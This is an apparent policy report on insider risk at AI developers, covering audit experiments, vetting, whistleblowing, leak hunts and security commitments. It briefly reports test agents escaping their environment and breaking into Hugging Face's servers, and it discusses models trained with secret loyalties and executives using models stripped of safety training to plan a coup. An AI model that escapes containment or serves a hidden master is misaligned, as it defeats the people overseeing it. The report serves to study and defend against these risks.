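If the access looks like part of a theft, such as when someone who is about to leave opens hundreds of conversations, the developer should delay the warning message so that investigators can save the records first.

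#### Testing whether it works

AI developers regularly run randomised experiments on their products, so they have the skills to test the message this way. The company should randomise employees rather than individual accesses, because receiving one message will affect an employee's behaviour at every later access. When an employee first has an unexplained access, software randomly assigns them to the message group or a comparison group and keeps them there. A reviewer who doesn't know which group the employee is in then classifies each later unexplained access as missing paperwork or as having no work reason. Without this classification, the message might appear to reduce snooping when people had only learned to write down ticket numbers.

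The number of staff needed depends on how common the behaviour is. Write p for the share who would do it again without the message and q for the share with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

| What the developer counts | Without message | With message | Staff per group |
|---|---|---|---|
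| Confirmed snooping, at the hospital's rates | 40% | 2% | About 15 |
| Any further unexplained access | 40% | 20% | About 80 |
| Confirmed snooping, less common | 10% | 5% | About 430 |
| Confirmed snooping, rare | 2% | 1% | About 2,300 |

These rates are invented, except for the hospital's. They illustrate why a single developer could easily measure whether the message reduces unexplained accesses but might never have enough confirmed snoopers to measure its effect on snooping itself. Several developers could run the same test and combine their results by sharing only counts, which reveal no secrets.

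Leaving one group without any message for months would be hard to defend. The hospital knew, or could have known, about 225 staff who had snooped, and while it waited they improperly opened patients' records another 326 times. A developer could instead message everyone, sending half the neutral question and half a firmer version that mentions penalties. This would help separate the effect of information from the effect of fear. The developer could also compare messages sent the same day with messages sent a week later, though the hospital's figures suggest the difference would be fairly small and would take a larger group to detect.

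Studying first offences requires a different experiment, and nobody seems to have run one on snooping. The developer could include all staff who can open conversations, even those with a clean record, and send a random half of their teams a short monthly note with the number of accesses reviewers had checked and the number that had led to discipline. It would then count how many people in each group made their first improper access, as judged by a reviewer. Randomising whole teams is better than randomising individuals because colleagues will talk about the note, but it requires more people because members of a team tend to behave alike.

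## Vetting, working conditions and staff who raise concerns

A developer's first chance to prevent insider abuse is when it decides whom to hire. Later it can influence how staff feel about the company, how readily they report problems and what they take with them when they leave. Researchers have tested very little of this, and most of the evidence consists of case studies of insiders who were caught.

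### What vetting can find

An ordinary commercial background check covers criminal records and past jobs. For a US government security clearance, investigators also look at a person's finances, foreign contacts and travel, drug use, mental health treatment and social media, and sometimes use a polygraph test, according to Gekker and colleagues. They look for past offences and for anything others could use to pressure the person, such as large debts.

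It is hard to tell whether either kind of check predicts misuse, because people who fail don't get access, so nobody learns whether they would have misused it. Gekker and colleagues argue for deeper checks at AI developers. They rely on expert judgement and past cases, without data on how much misuse such checks prevent.

Arrest records look like a poor guide to which staff will abuse their access. In 2005 the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon's CERT published a study of 49 cases in which insiders had sabotaged their employers' computer systems. About 30% of the insiders had an arrest record, so a check for arrests would have missed the other 70%. Brame and colleagues estimated in 2012 that police arrest about the same share of Americans at least once by the age of 23. Technical staff probably have fewer arrests than the general population, so an arrest record may still be some evidence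 of risk.

*Criminal Background and Job Performance* (Minor, Persico and Weiss, 2018) compared call-centre workers with and without criminal records. Those with records were slightly more likely to be dismissed for misconduct, but only in sales jobs.

Vetting at hiring also cannot detect motives that arise later. Aldrich Ames joined the CIA in 1962 and began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1985, when he was short of money during a divorce. The US government has since moved towards checking the records of staff with security clearances continuously, instead of every five or ten years.

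Ames also passed two polygraph tests while he was spying. In 2003 a committee of the US National Research Council calculated how such tests would perform on 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies, under generous assumptions about accuracy.

| How strict the test is | Spies who fail | Innocent staff who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enough to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
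| Lenient enough to spare most innocent staff | 2 of 10 | 39 | 5% |

Polygraph screening has the same base rate problem as behavioural monitoring, so AI developers lose little from the US ban on most private employers routinely using polygraphs.

### Applicants using someone else's identity

A background check can't vet an applicant who uses a stolen identity, because it examines the wrong person's history. North Korea's government earns money by placing IT workers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. Helpers in the United States receive the company laptops. In July 2025, one helper, Christina Chapman of Arizona, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison for a scheme that placed workers at 309 US companies and brought in more than $17 million.

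KnowBe4, which trains other companies' staff in security, hired one of these workers in 2024 after four video interviews and a clean background check. Its monitoring software detected the new laptop loading malware, and the security team cut the machine off within about half an hour. Although vetting had failed, KnowBe4's practice of giving new staff very little access at first (least privilege) limited what the worker could reach, and KnowBe4 said it lost no data.

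AI has made the scheme easier to run. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its model Claude to pass interviews and then do the job, including people who seemed unable to write code or professional English without it.

Most of these workers seem to want the salary, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it. US prosecutors also allege that someone overseas used the scheme to access restricted military data at a California company that makes AI-powered equipment.

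A developer can cheaply prevent much of the hiring of people under false identities. It can require every new hire to show identity documents in person and collect their laptop at the same visit, and it can require its contractors to do the same. This only confirms identity, so it wouldn't stop an intelligence service from sending someone under their real name.

### Clearances for AI staff

Gekker and colleagues describe two ways to bring government vetting to AI developers. The government could extend its clearances to researchers in sensitive jobs, or investigators could do only parts of the process, such as a check for links to foreign intelligence services, without issuing a formal clearance. Staff with more sensitive access would face deeper checks, and the company would repeat the checks periodically and whenever someone's access changed significantly.

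In the paper, experts ranked this tenth for cost-effectiveness among AI security priorities and did not place it among the ten most important. Clearances would let a developer's security staff read classified warnings about who is targeting the company, a benefit that doesn't depend on predicting anyone's behaviour.

US clearances normally require citizenship, so requiring them for all staff would exclude many talented foreigners. MacroPolo, a US think tank, studied leading researchers who had published at a major AI conference in 2022. Of those working at US institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Some of those with Chinese degrees will have become US citizens, but a developer that required citizenship would still lose many of its best candidates, possibly to foreign rivals. Gekker and colleagues concede that overly strict rules can slow research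 and put off talented people.

The objection is much weaker if deep vetting covers only the people who can copy weights or approve someone else's access. RAND would let at most 20 people copy weights, and a developer can find 20 people who qualify without changing whom it hires as researchers. Vetting everyone that deeply would also create files on thousands of employees' debts and psychiatric treatment, which would be valuable to spies. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background-check records on 21.5 million people.

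### How a grievance becomes an incident

Most insiders who do harm probably didn't plan to when they were hired, so what happens at work matters as well as vetting. *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Eric Shaw and Laura Sellers, 2015) describes how an ordinary employee typically comes to commit a harmful act. The examples here are invented.

| Stage | What it covers | Example at an AI developer |
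|---|---|---|
| Predisposition | What someone brings to the job, such as earlier rule-breaking or trouble getting on with people | An engineer left two earlier jobs after disputes |
| Stress | Personal, financial or professional trouble | Managers cancel the engineer's project in the middle of a divorce |
| Concerning behaviour | Conduct that other people can see | The engineer sends angry messages and breaks security rules |
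| Unhelpful response | The employer ignores the problem or makes it worse | A manager avoids the subject for months, then threatens dismissal |
| Harmful act | Theft, sabotage or a damaging leak | The engineer wrecks a colleague's training run |

The model's most useful idea is that the employer's own response is part of the path to abuse. A manager can't do much about an employee's divorce, but can explain why a project ended and find the employee other work. Summary dismissal can also be dangerous if it infuriates someone whose passwords still work.

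Shaw and Sellers built the path from cases that ended in harm, but most people who go through several of its stages never harm anyone. The 2005 sabotage study has the same limitation. It found that 85% of the insiders had a grievance beforehand and that 80% had behaved in ways that worried people around them, without comparing them with colleagues who committed no sabotage.

Suppose a developer has 5,000 employees, 2 of them malicious, and that each year 10% of the honest staff and 80% of the malicious insiders behave in some worrying way. That would be about 500 people, of whom fewer than 2 on average would be malicious. An employer that assumed they were guilty would be wrong more than 99% of the time, but offering a conversation, some leave or a lighter workload would help nearly all of them.

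### Whether better treatment reduces harm

In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon surveyed a small group of organisations and found that those with more supportive practices reported fewer insider incidents. They were studying perceived organisational support, meaning employees' belief that their employer values their work and cares about their wellbeing.

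That is a correlation, and it has other plausible explanations. A well-run organisation may both treat people decently and secure its systems. A series of incidents may make an employer more suspicious of its staff and therefore less supportive.

The nearest thing to a test is a much older study of ordinary theft, Jerald Greenberg's *Employee Theft as a Reaction to Underpayment Inequity* (1990). A US manufacturer cut pay by 15% for ten weeks at two of its plants. Managers at one plant explained the reasons at length and expressed regret, while managers at the other made a short announcement. A third plant kept its normal pay.

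Theft rose at both plants that cut pay, but much more at the one where managers had explained little, and it fell again when pay returned to normal. Greenberg measured theft from stock records instead of asking people whether they stole. Three plants are a tiny sample, and they could have differed in other ways. Still, this is better evidence than the survey, and it suggests that a decent explanation can prevent some of the harm a bad decision causes.

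An AI developer that cancels a research project or moves a team can apply this at almost no cost. It should also think about staff it doesn't employ directly, such as outsourced support workers, whom criminals bribed at Coinbase. Better pay makes a bribe less tempting, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. These measures won't affect someone who took the job to spy.

### Colleagues who noticed and said nothing

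Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan, who study nuclear security, collected past failures in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). Their cases range from thefts of nuclear material to the murder of Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi by her bodyguards. They warn managers not to assume that insider problems happen only elsewhere, that background checks will solve them or that staff follow security rules.

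They also found that people often see warning signs and fail to act on them. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. Colleagues had heard him defend violent extremism, and a later Senate report said that two of them had called him a "ticking time bomb", but his official evaluations stayed positive.

Jack Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard with a top-secret clearance, shared classified documents in online chat groups until his arrest in April 2023. The Air Force's inspector general found that members of his unit knew of as many as four occasions when he had shown a suspicious interest in intelligence. A few deliberately withheld what they knew from security officials, partly because they feared an overreaction.

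Bunn and Sagan chose cases where something had gone wrong, and warning signs look clearer in hindsight. Nobody has a comparable list of cases where a colleague spoke up and prevented an incident, or where someone reported an innocent person.

Broader figures suggest that employers depend on people speaking up. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners analysed 1,921 cases of workplace fraud for its 2024 report. Tips exposed 43% of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and about half of the tips came from employees. The report covers only detected cases, so it can't show what share of fraud goes unreported.

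The case of Teixeira's unit suggests that staff will report more if the first response is mild. An engineer who notices something odd will wait for proof if the only known result of a report is a security guard at a colleague's desk, but may speak up early if the colleague is usually just questioned in private or loses one permission until they have explained.

### When someone leaves

xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, in August 2025. As PPC Land's *xAI sues former engineer for allegedly stealing ChatGPT beating technology* describes, Li had joined in February 2024 as one of about 20 early engineers and had access across the company's technology. xAI alleges that he copied confidential data to personal storage on 25 July 2025 and resigned three days later to take a job at OpenAI.

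The suit also alleges that Li sold about $7 million in shares shortly before he quit and later admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). Li denies wrongdoing.

The first claim in xAI's *Complaint* (2025) is that Li broke his confidentiality agreement. Such an agreement gives the company grounds to sue, but it can't prevent an employee from taking files.

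The US District Court for the Northern District of California ordered Li to return xAI's confidential files and list in writing the devices and accounts that held them (*Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order*, 2025). The court also temporarily barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI, according to Reuters (*Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI*, 2025).

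Getting files back through a court is slow and uncertain. Li's lawyer argued that parts of the order could make Li incriminate himself in a possible criminal case, as Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported. Even if all the files are returned, that doesn't prove that no other copy exists.

xAI also sued OpenAI, without success. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed that case for good because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that its engineers knew he might have done so, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that Li never worked there and that it never acquired xAI's secrets. The suit against Li himself was still open at that point.

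Lin wrote that asking candidates about their past work is routine. A developer therefore can't expect a court to stop former staff from describing their experience in interviews, and its process for departing staff should focus on files and access.

If xAI's dates are right, cutting off Li's access on the day he resigned would have been three days too late. A developer should search back through a departing employee's activity, as CERT recommends for email. It may also have warning signs from before the resignation. For example, private companies often have to approve or arrange share sales, so they know who has just sold. Most people sell for ordinary reasons, such as buying a house, but a developer should ask about a large sale and a large upload in the same week.

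Removing people's access promptly when they leave still matters. In the 2005 sabotage study, most of the insiders were former employees, and fewer than half had authorised access at the time of the attack. Many used shared or compromised accounts, so the developer has to change the shared passwords a departing person knew and cancel the keys their programs use, as well as close their main login.

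When an engineer leaves, an AI developer also has to end the access of every AI agent the engineer has running, and there may be many. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a California case in which a court had barred a former employee from using his old employer's information. In July 2026 a judge found that he had broken the order by keeping AI agents running that either were developed using that information or could still access it.

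### OpenAI staff who warned about security

The controls described so far depend on the company wanting to hear about its weaknesses. According to the five people Reuters interviewed for the AsiaOne story, OpenAI staff took security concerns to senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The staff argued that the company's controls were so lax that outsiders, including foreign governments, could get sensitive information about its technology fairly easily. Some came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

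Besides the shared code repository, they were worried about research documentation, much of which OpenAI had kept on GitHub and the messaging service Slack. OpenAI has since restricted access to sensitive work. According to EconoTimes' summary, *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026), the sources also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments where it tests models. OpenAI told Reuters that its internal tools now receive regular reviews.

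Elana Widmann, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company is one of the most targeted organisations in the world and invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and states. In her view, its recent actions show the security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively".

OpenAI put more people on the problem in 2026. It said 25% of its product engineers took part in a "security sprint" to find and fix weaknesses. On 2 November it announced another sprint, with outside researchers from the company Cathedral Systems, and said it would more than quadruple its rewards for people who report critical flaws. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI did not give a start date for that sprint or amounts for the rewards. Outsiders would need to know which weaknesses the engineers fixed, not just how many engineers took part, to judge the results.

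Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says the company's HR department gave him an official warning for taking a security concern to the board. As Zvi recounts in *OpenAI #8*, Aschenbrenner says he wrote a memo on protecting model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and shared it with the board after a major security incident. He says HR also called the concern racist and unconstructive. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 over an alleged leak, which he disputes, and said his security concerns were not the reason.

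Concern about espionage can turn into suspicion of colleagues because of where they were born, and a personnel department is right to watch for that. But if it punishes an employee for sending the board a memo about a security weakness, the next person who finds one will hesitate to report it.

In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns about risks, though Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed out that they offered few details. A month earlier, OpenAI had dropped exit agreements under which staff could lose shares they had already earned if they later criticised the company.

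A former xAI engineer alleges in a 2026 lawsuit that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about Grok's safety and bias, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*.

### The three dismissed researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026).

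Two of them, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of a serious incident. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI also asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate, and Korbak was METR's technical contact.

*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) gives the fullest account of both sides. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. He wrote that talking to METR was his job.

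Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says that the company had given her that access for recruiting, and that she asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it, but that the department never finished doing so.

Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety above the company's near-term interests. In a joint letter published on 8 October, the researchers said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. They denied leaking to The Information, a news site, concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model. They also feared that OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving outside auditors less access, and said such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past".

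OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, but it has not made the specifics public or linked the dismissals to METR.

Outsiders can't tell from this evidence who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold details, because describing what someone leaked can repeat the leak and the three have a right to some privacy. But the remaining staff also don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong, so their safest choice is to tell outside auditors less, even if OpenAI never intended that.

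If Wang's account is right, ordinary access control would have prevented her part of the dispute. Permission to read an executive's email should expire automatically, like permission to read a user's conversation.

### Reporting a danger without taking files

A developer can protect people who report dangers without excusing theft if it bases its policy on what someone took and whom they gave it to. Motives are a poor test, because a thief can claim good ones and an honest critic may also be angry about a missed promotion. The law may protect some disclosures that a company would rather punish, but one possible policy would treat five kinds of act as follows.

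| What the employee does | How the company responds |
|---|---|
| Tells the reporting channel which documents or log entries to look at | Protects the employee, even if the concern proves mistaken |
| Gives an approved auditor material within the agreed scope | Treats it as ordinary work |
| Gives the auditor something outside that scope by mistake | Corrects the mistake and clarifies the scope |
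| Keeps a few relevant pages after the channel has failed to act | Has an independent reviewer decide whether this was necessary |
| Copies model weights, a whole repository or many users' conversations | Treats it as theft, whatever the stated reason |

The best safeguard is to make it unnecessary for staff to copy user data as evidence. Suppose a support agent suspects that a manager is reading an ex-partner's conversations. The agent reports the manager's name and the approximate dates through the reporting channel, and an investigator pulls the log entries. The company gets evidence that nobody has tampered with, the conversations stay in its systems, and the agent doesn't have to justify keeping private chats on a home computer.

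A reporting channel works only if staff trust it. Reports should go to someone outside the accused person's chain of command, and staff should be able to report anonymously. The person who reports should get an answer by a fixed date. Those who signed the 2024 open letter asked for an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and agreed that once an adequate route existed, staff should use it first.

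Some evidence suggests that internal reporting channels help. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied reports from more than 1,000 US public companies. Companies whose staff used internal channels more had fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines in later years. Companies that encourage reports may also be better managed in other ways, so this too is only a correlation. But it suggests that a developer shouldn't take a low number of reports as good news.

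### How leak hunts silence staff

The tools used to catch employees who snoop on user data can also identify employees who criticize the company. An audit log, for example, can show who opened a memo that a journalist later quoted. Investigators looking for the source of the leak may start with everyone who opened the memo and then check which of them have been in touch with outsiders. Most of those who opened it will be innocent, and many will learn that they were suspects.

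They may then become reluctant to open, forward or ask about anything sensitive, including evidence that a colleague is abusing access. As at Ring, a colleague's report may be the only way misuse comes to light. If staff are afraid to report it, the developer loses a source of detection that software can't easily replace. No study seems to have measured the size of this effect at technology companies, but Teixeira's unit shows that fear of the security department can keep people quiet.

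Executives can also easily misuse leak investigations. In 2016 Jes Staley, then chief executive of the British bank Barclays, asked its security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter criticising a senior hire. The team had ordinary investigative powers and was following his instructions. Regulators fined Staley £642,430 in 2018.

A developer still has to investigate real leaks, since a stolen training method does the same damage whoever receives it. The developer can limit the side effects by defining in writing what investigators may search and denying them access to messages sent to the reporting channel or to approved auditors. Someone who doesn't report to the executives embarrassed by the leak should approve the search before it starts. Anyone the company then dismisses should get the reasons in writing and a chance to contest them before an independent reviewer.

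## Outside checks on executives and administrators

Someone inside the company has to run each of these controls. An administrator grants permissions, and a security team reads the alerts. Executives appoint both and can close an investigation, including one into themselves.

Dividing duties works fairly well on administrators because they usually can't dismiss a colleague who refuses a request, but it works badly on a chief executive, who can. Only people whose jobs the executive doesn't control can reliably check an executive, such as regulators, courts, outside auditors and, in some companies, independent directors.

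### When the people in charge misuse the data

ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, had a department called Internal Audit and Risk Control that investigated staff misconduct. In the summer of 2022, members of the department tried to find out who had leaked internal material to the press by looking up the TikTok data of journalists who had written about the company, including Emily Baker-White of Forbes and Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times. They used the journalists' IP addresses, which give a rough location, to check whether the journalists had been near any ByteDance employees. They also looked up people connected to the journalists, but didn't find the leaker.

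That October, Forbes reported that the department had planned to track the locations of particular Americans. TikTok denied that anyone had used the app to target journalists. In December, after an investigation by an outside law firm, ByteDance admitted that its staff had done so. Four employees lost their jobs, and the company removed the department's access to US user data.

Matching each access to a recorded reason would not have caught this, because the auditors were working on a real case and tracing leaks was part of their job. A developer has to decide in advance that finding a leaker is never an acceptable reason to open a user's data. The temptation could be greater at an AI developer, since a journalist's chatbot history may contain interview notes and sources' names.

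Uber had an internal tool, known as "God View", that showed where its cars and customers were. In November 2014, BuzzFeed News reported that the head of Uber's New York office had used it to track a BuzzFeed reporter who was on her way to meet him. Uber responded that it had a strict policy against such use and closely monitored access.

New York's attorney general investigated Uber, which agreed in January 2016 to encrypt riders' locations and require two-factor authentication for staff to see especially sensitive data. Uber also paid $20,000 for reporting an unrelated data breach late.

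According to the FTC's complaint of August 2017, Uber built an automated system to flag improper access by staff in December 2014, but stopped using it in less than a year. From August 2015 to May 2016, the company was slow to follow up on alerts. For about the first six months of that period, it monitored access to the accounts of selected high-profile users, such as Uber's own executives, but checked access to other users' accounts only when an employee reported a colleague.

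Uber settled with the FTC and agreed to outside assessments of its privacy programme every two years for 20 years. But in late 2016, during the FTC's investigation, hackers had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers. Uber had paid them $100,000 and hidden the breach from the FTC and the public for about a year. The FTC toughened its order, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing the agency. An outside check can fail if it relies on what the head of security chooses to disclose, although it carries a threat of prosecution that an internal review lacks.

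An order from a regulator can also help employees refuse their boss. Soon after Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he directed staff to give an outside writer full access to the company's systems, according to a 2024 letter from the FTC's chair, Lina Khan. Security employees feared this would break an FTC order protecting users' data, so they arranged for other employees to look things up instead, and no outsider got direct access. An internal policy would have given them a much weaker reason to refuse, because Musk could have changed it immediately.

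### Leaders with exclusive access to powerful models

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn in *AI-enabled coups* of a much larger abuse, in which a very small group could seize power by controlling AI. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize power needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians, and some of them could refuse or warn others. AI that can do those people's work would remove this obstacle.

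In one route they describe, senior people at an AI developer or in government might keep exclusive access to a model with superhuman abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy and weapons development, then use it to gain more power until they could stage a coup. For example, a chief executive could have thousands of copies of an unreleased model search for weaknesses in government computer systems. The executive would not have to recruit human hackers, who might object, and the copies would not refuse if someone had removed their safety training. If the executive's requests weren't logged, nobody else would know.

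Another route is a secret loyalty, in which an insider trains a model to serve one person's interests while it appears to behave normally. The model keeps that loyalty after a government or army adopts it. This is the kind of trojan that Reese and colleagues' programme studied, but with far higher stakes.

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties and share their most advanced systems with several outside parties. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, oversee developers more closely and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal model could not control all of those systems.

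#### Objections

Nobody is known to have attempted a coup like this, and the argument depends on AI that can replace people in a wide range of jobs. A leader with an excellent hacking model still has no army, and a government can cut the power to a data centre. These are good reasons to think that a coup would be hard in the near future, but weaker reasons to delay the safeguards, because a leader who already has exclusive access to such a model could block them. Logging what executives do with internal models also takes few resources, and it is worthwhile even if the risk of a coup is tiny, since an executive may misuse a model in many smaller ways.

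Sharing advanced systems with outsiders could increase other risks, such as theft, because every extra organisation with a copy of the weights is another place to steal them from. Letting outsiders use the model only through a narrow service on the developer's own machines would largely address this concern. It would also still ensure that the developer's leaders are not the only people who know what the model can do.

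Closer government oversight also gives more power to governments, which already control armies. The proposal partly addresses this by restricting governments' own use of AI. An agency that answers only to a president is a poor safeguard against that president, so courts and legislatures would also need a role in oversight.

The hardest objection to having a model refuse orders from its developer's leaders is that it might also refuse a legitimate correction, such as an order to shut down. A coup might well make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust the AI with enormous power and would have few people left to check on it, though some people argue that humans who seize power would at least prevent AI from seizing it. A developer can avoid part of the conflict between refusal and correction by requiring unusual requests to be approved by someone the chief executive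 can't dismiss, so that the model doesn't have to judge the chief executive's motives.

Audits for secret loyalties are the least developed safeguard. As with other hidden behaviours, an auditor would do better to examine the training records, and who could change them, than to examine the finished weights.

### The insiders that Anthropic's promise left out

Developers' security promises have often not covered their most powerful insiders. Anthropic's case is the best documented because the company published both the exclusion and the change that widened it. In May 2025, Anthropic was preparing to apply a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, to its newest model. Under its policy at the time, the security protections were meant to make the company "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

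The policy listed "internal employees" among those attackers, but a footnote limited which employees this covered. Anthropic promised "robust controls to mitigate basic insider risk" but considered risks from "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders to be out of scope". A basic insider was someone without "persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights", and a sophisticated insider was someone who "has persistent access or can request time-limited access" to them.

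The policy classed insiders as "sophisticated" if their jobs involved those systems or a state had compromised them, and as "basic" otherwise, regardless of their skill.

Anthropic made this change on 14 May 2025, eight days before it activated the protections. In its list of revisions, Anthropic calls the change minor and explains that it had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The edit was short, but it meant that the promise no longer covered the employees best placed to steal a model.

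#### Who counts as sophisticated

The wording later led to a public argument about other companies' staff. Anthropic runs its models in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A critic pointed out that executives and managers there can access the machines that process the weights, so on a literal reading they are sophisticated insiders and the promise doesn't cover them. Two of those companies also compete with Anthropic, and the policy was supposed to protect against corporate espionage.

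An Anthropic employee replied that they had understood the term to mean people authorised to access the weights, and were not sure why the policy used the broader wording. On the employee's reading, a data centre worker who can touch the machines but isn't permitted to see the weights is a basic insider, and Anthropic had promised to protect against basic insiders. The employee had the impression that Anthropic kept this promise, but was not responsible for that judgement and didn't know all the details.

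The critic also doubted the promise was true, arguing that a moderately skilled team with unlimited physical access could probably extract the weights. Another participant disagreed, citing Amazon's Nitro system. Amazon designed Nitro so that none of its staff can read customers' data, and the security firm NCC Group has reviewed it. This is good evidence about employees working through the normal system, but weaker evidence about someone who takes the hardware apart. Makers of current AI chips don't claim that their chips resist that kind of attack.

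Under the literal reading, Anthropic's promise about corporate espionage doesn't cover managers at rival companies, while the narrower reading makes the promise much harder to keep. Anthropic could have settled the question by stating how many people, at which companies, the standard didn't cover.

#### Two different reasons

Anthropic's 2025 policy left out state programmes that target the company, including through a compromised insider. Anthropic's stated reason was that it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not make such groups much more dangerous, because they have other means of doing harm. This makes some sense for an intelligence service, but it doesn't explain why the policy also excluded an angry engineer with no state backing, who could publish the weights for anyone to use.

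In its February 2026 risk report, which Delaney and colleagues quote, Anthropic said the reason was that it had not yet invested enough in security to stop sophisticated insiders. That explanation is more candid and covers everyone in the category, but it is also more worrying, because the gap remains no matter how dangerous the models become.

#### The current policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, separates the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI can fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, every leading developer should be able to argue convincingly that even a malicious insider with the highest level of access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe.

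This would probably require written rules for internal use, and controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone from getting around them, "up to and including the company's CEO". It also covers insiders who alter a model without permission. This is close to what Davidson and colleagues ask for, and goes much further than the 2025 standard, which covered only theft.

But Anthropic lists this among its recommendations for the industry, which it says it "cannot commit to following" alone. It argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, it would let the least careful ones set the pace. thezvi is surprised that a company wouldn't at least try very hard to do what it thinks everyone should have to do. The argument about competition is also weaker here than it is for pausing a model, because logging the chief executive's requests and having outsiders read the log would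 hardly slow research.

Anthropic's plan relies on central development records, which the company wants AI to search for misconduct by insiders. The company also plans to publish the main findings and have at least one disinterested outside expert review them. If that expert can see records of what executives did, and the executives can't edit those records first, the plan could achieve much of what the recommendation calls for.

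#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Delaney and colleagues quote OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities as requiring safeguards that are robust to malicious actors, "either internal or external". The framework therefore has no exclusion like Anthropic's, but it also doesn't define an insider or specify which insiders the company can stop. This makes a breach harder to detect than it would be under a more specific commitment.

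Google DeepMind's framework describes protections for high-stakes internal uses of AI, but these are meant for models that undermine human control, not for executives who misuse models. The framework covers human insiders only indirectly, through RAND's security levels, so a model that Google assigns to SL3 or above should be safe from disgruntled employees. Of the three companies, Anthropic has attracted the most criticism, partly because it acknowledged in writing what it could not do.

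### What the law requires

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the main US law on the safety of the most advanced models. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". It must also cover catastrophic risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The developer must send the state a summary of its assessment of those risks, normally every three months. New York's RAISE Act has nearly the same text, according to Delaney and colleagues.

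Neither law sets a minimum standard for the framework. A developer could meet the requirement on insiders with a weak plan, as long as it published and followed the plan. In California, a developer that doesn't follow its plan can be fined up to $1 million, a small sum for these companies.

Incident reporting rules are also narrower than they look. In California, theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer that discovered an employee had copied its best model would not have to report the theft under that heading if nobody had been hurt. Anthropic's policy proposal, which would count the theft itself, is better because the state could act before anyone used the stolen model.

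SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose job is to assess or deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made the report monthly updates, and brief senior officers and directors every quarter. The law sensibly excludes an officer accused of wrongdoing from that briefing, since the accused may run the company.

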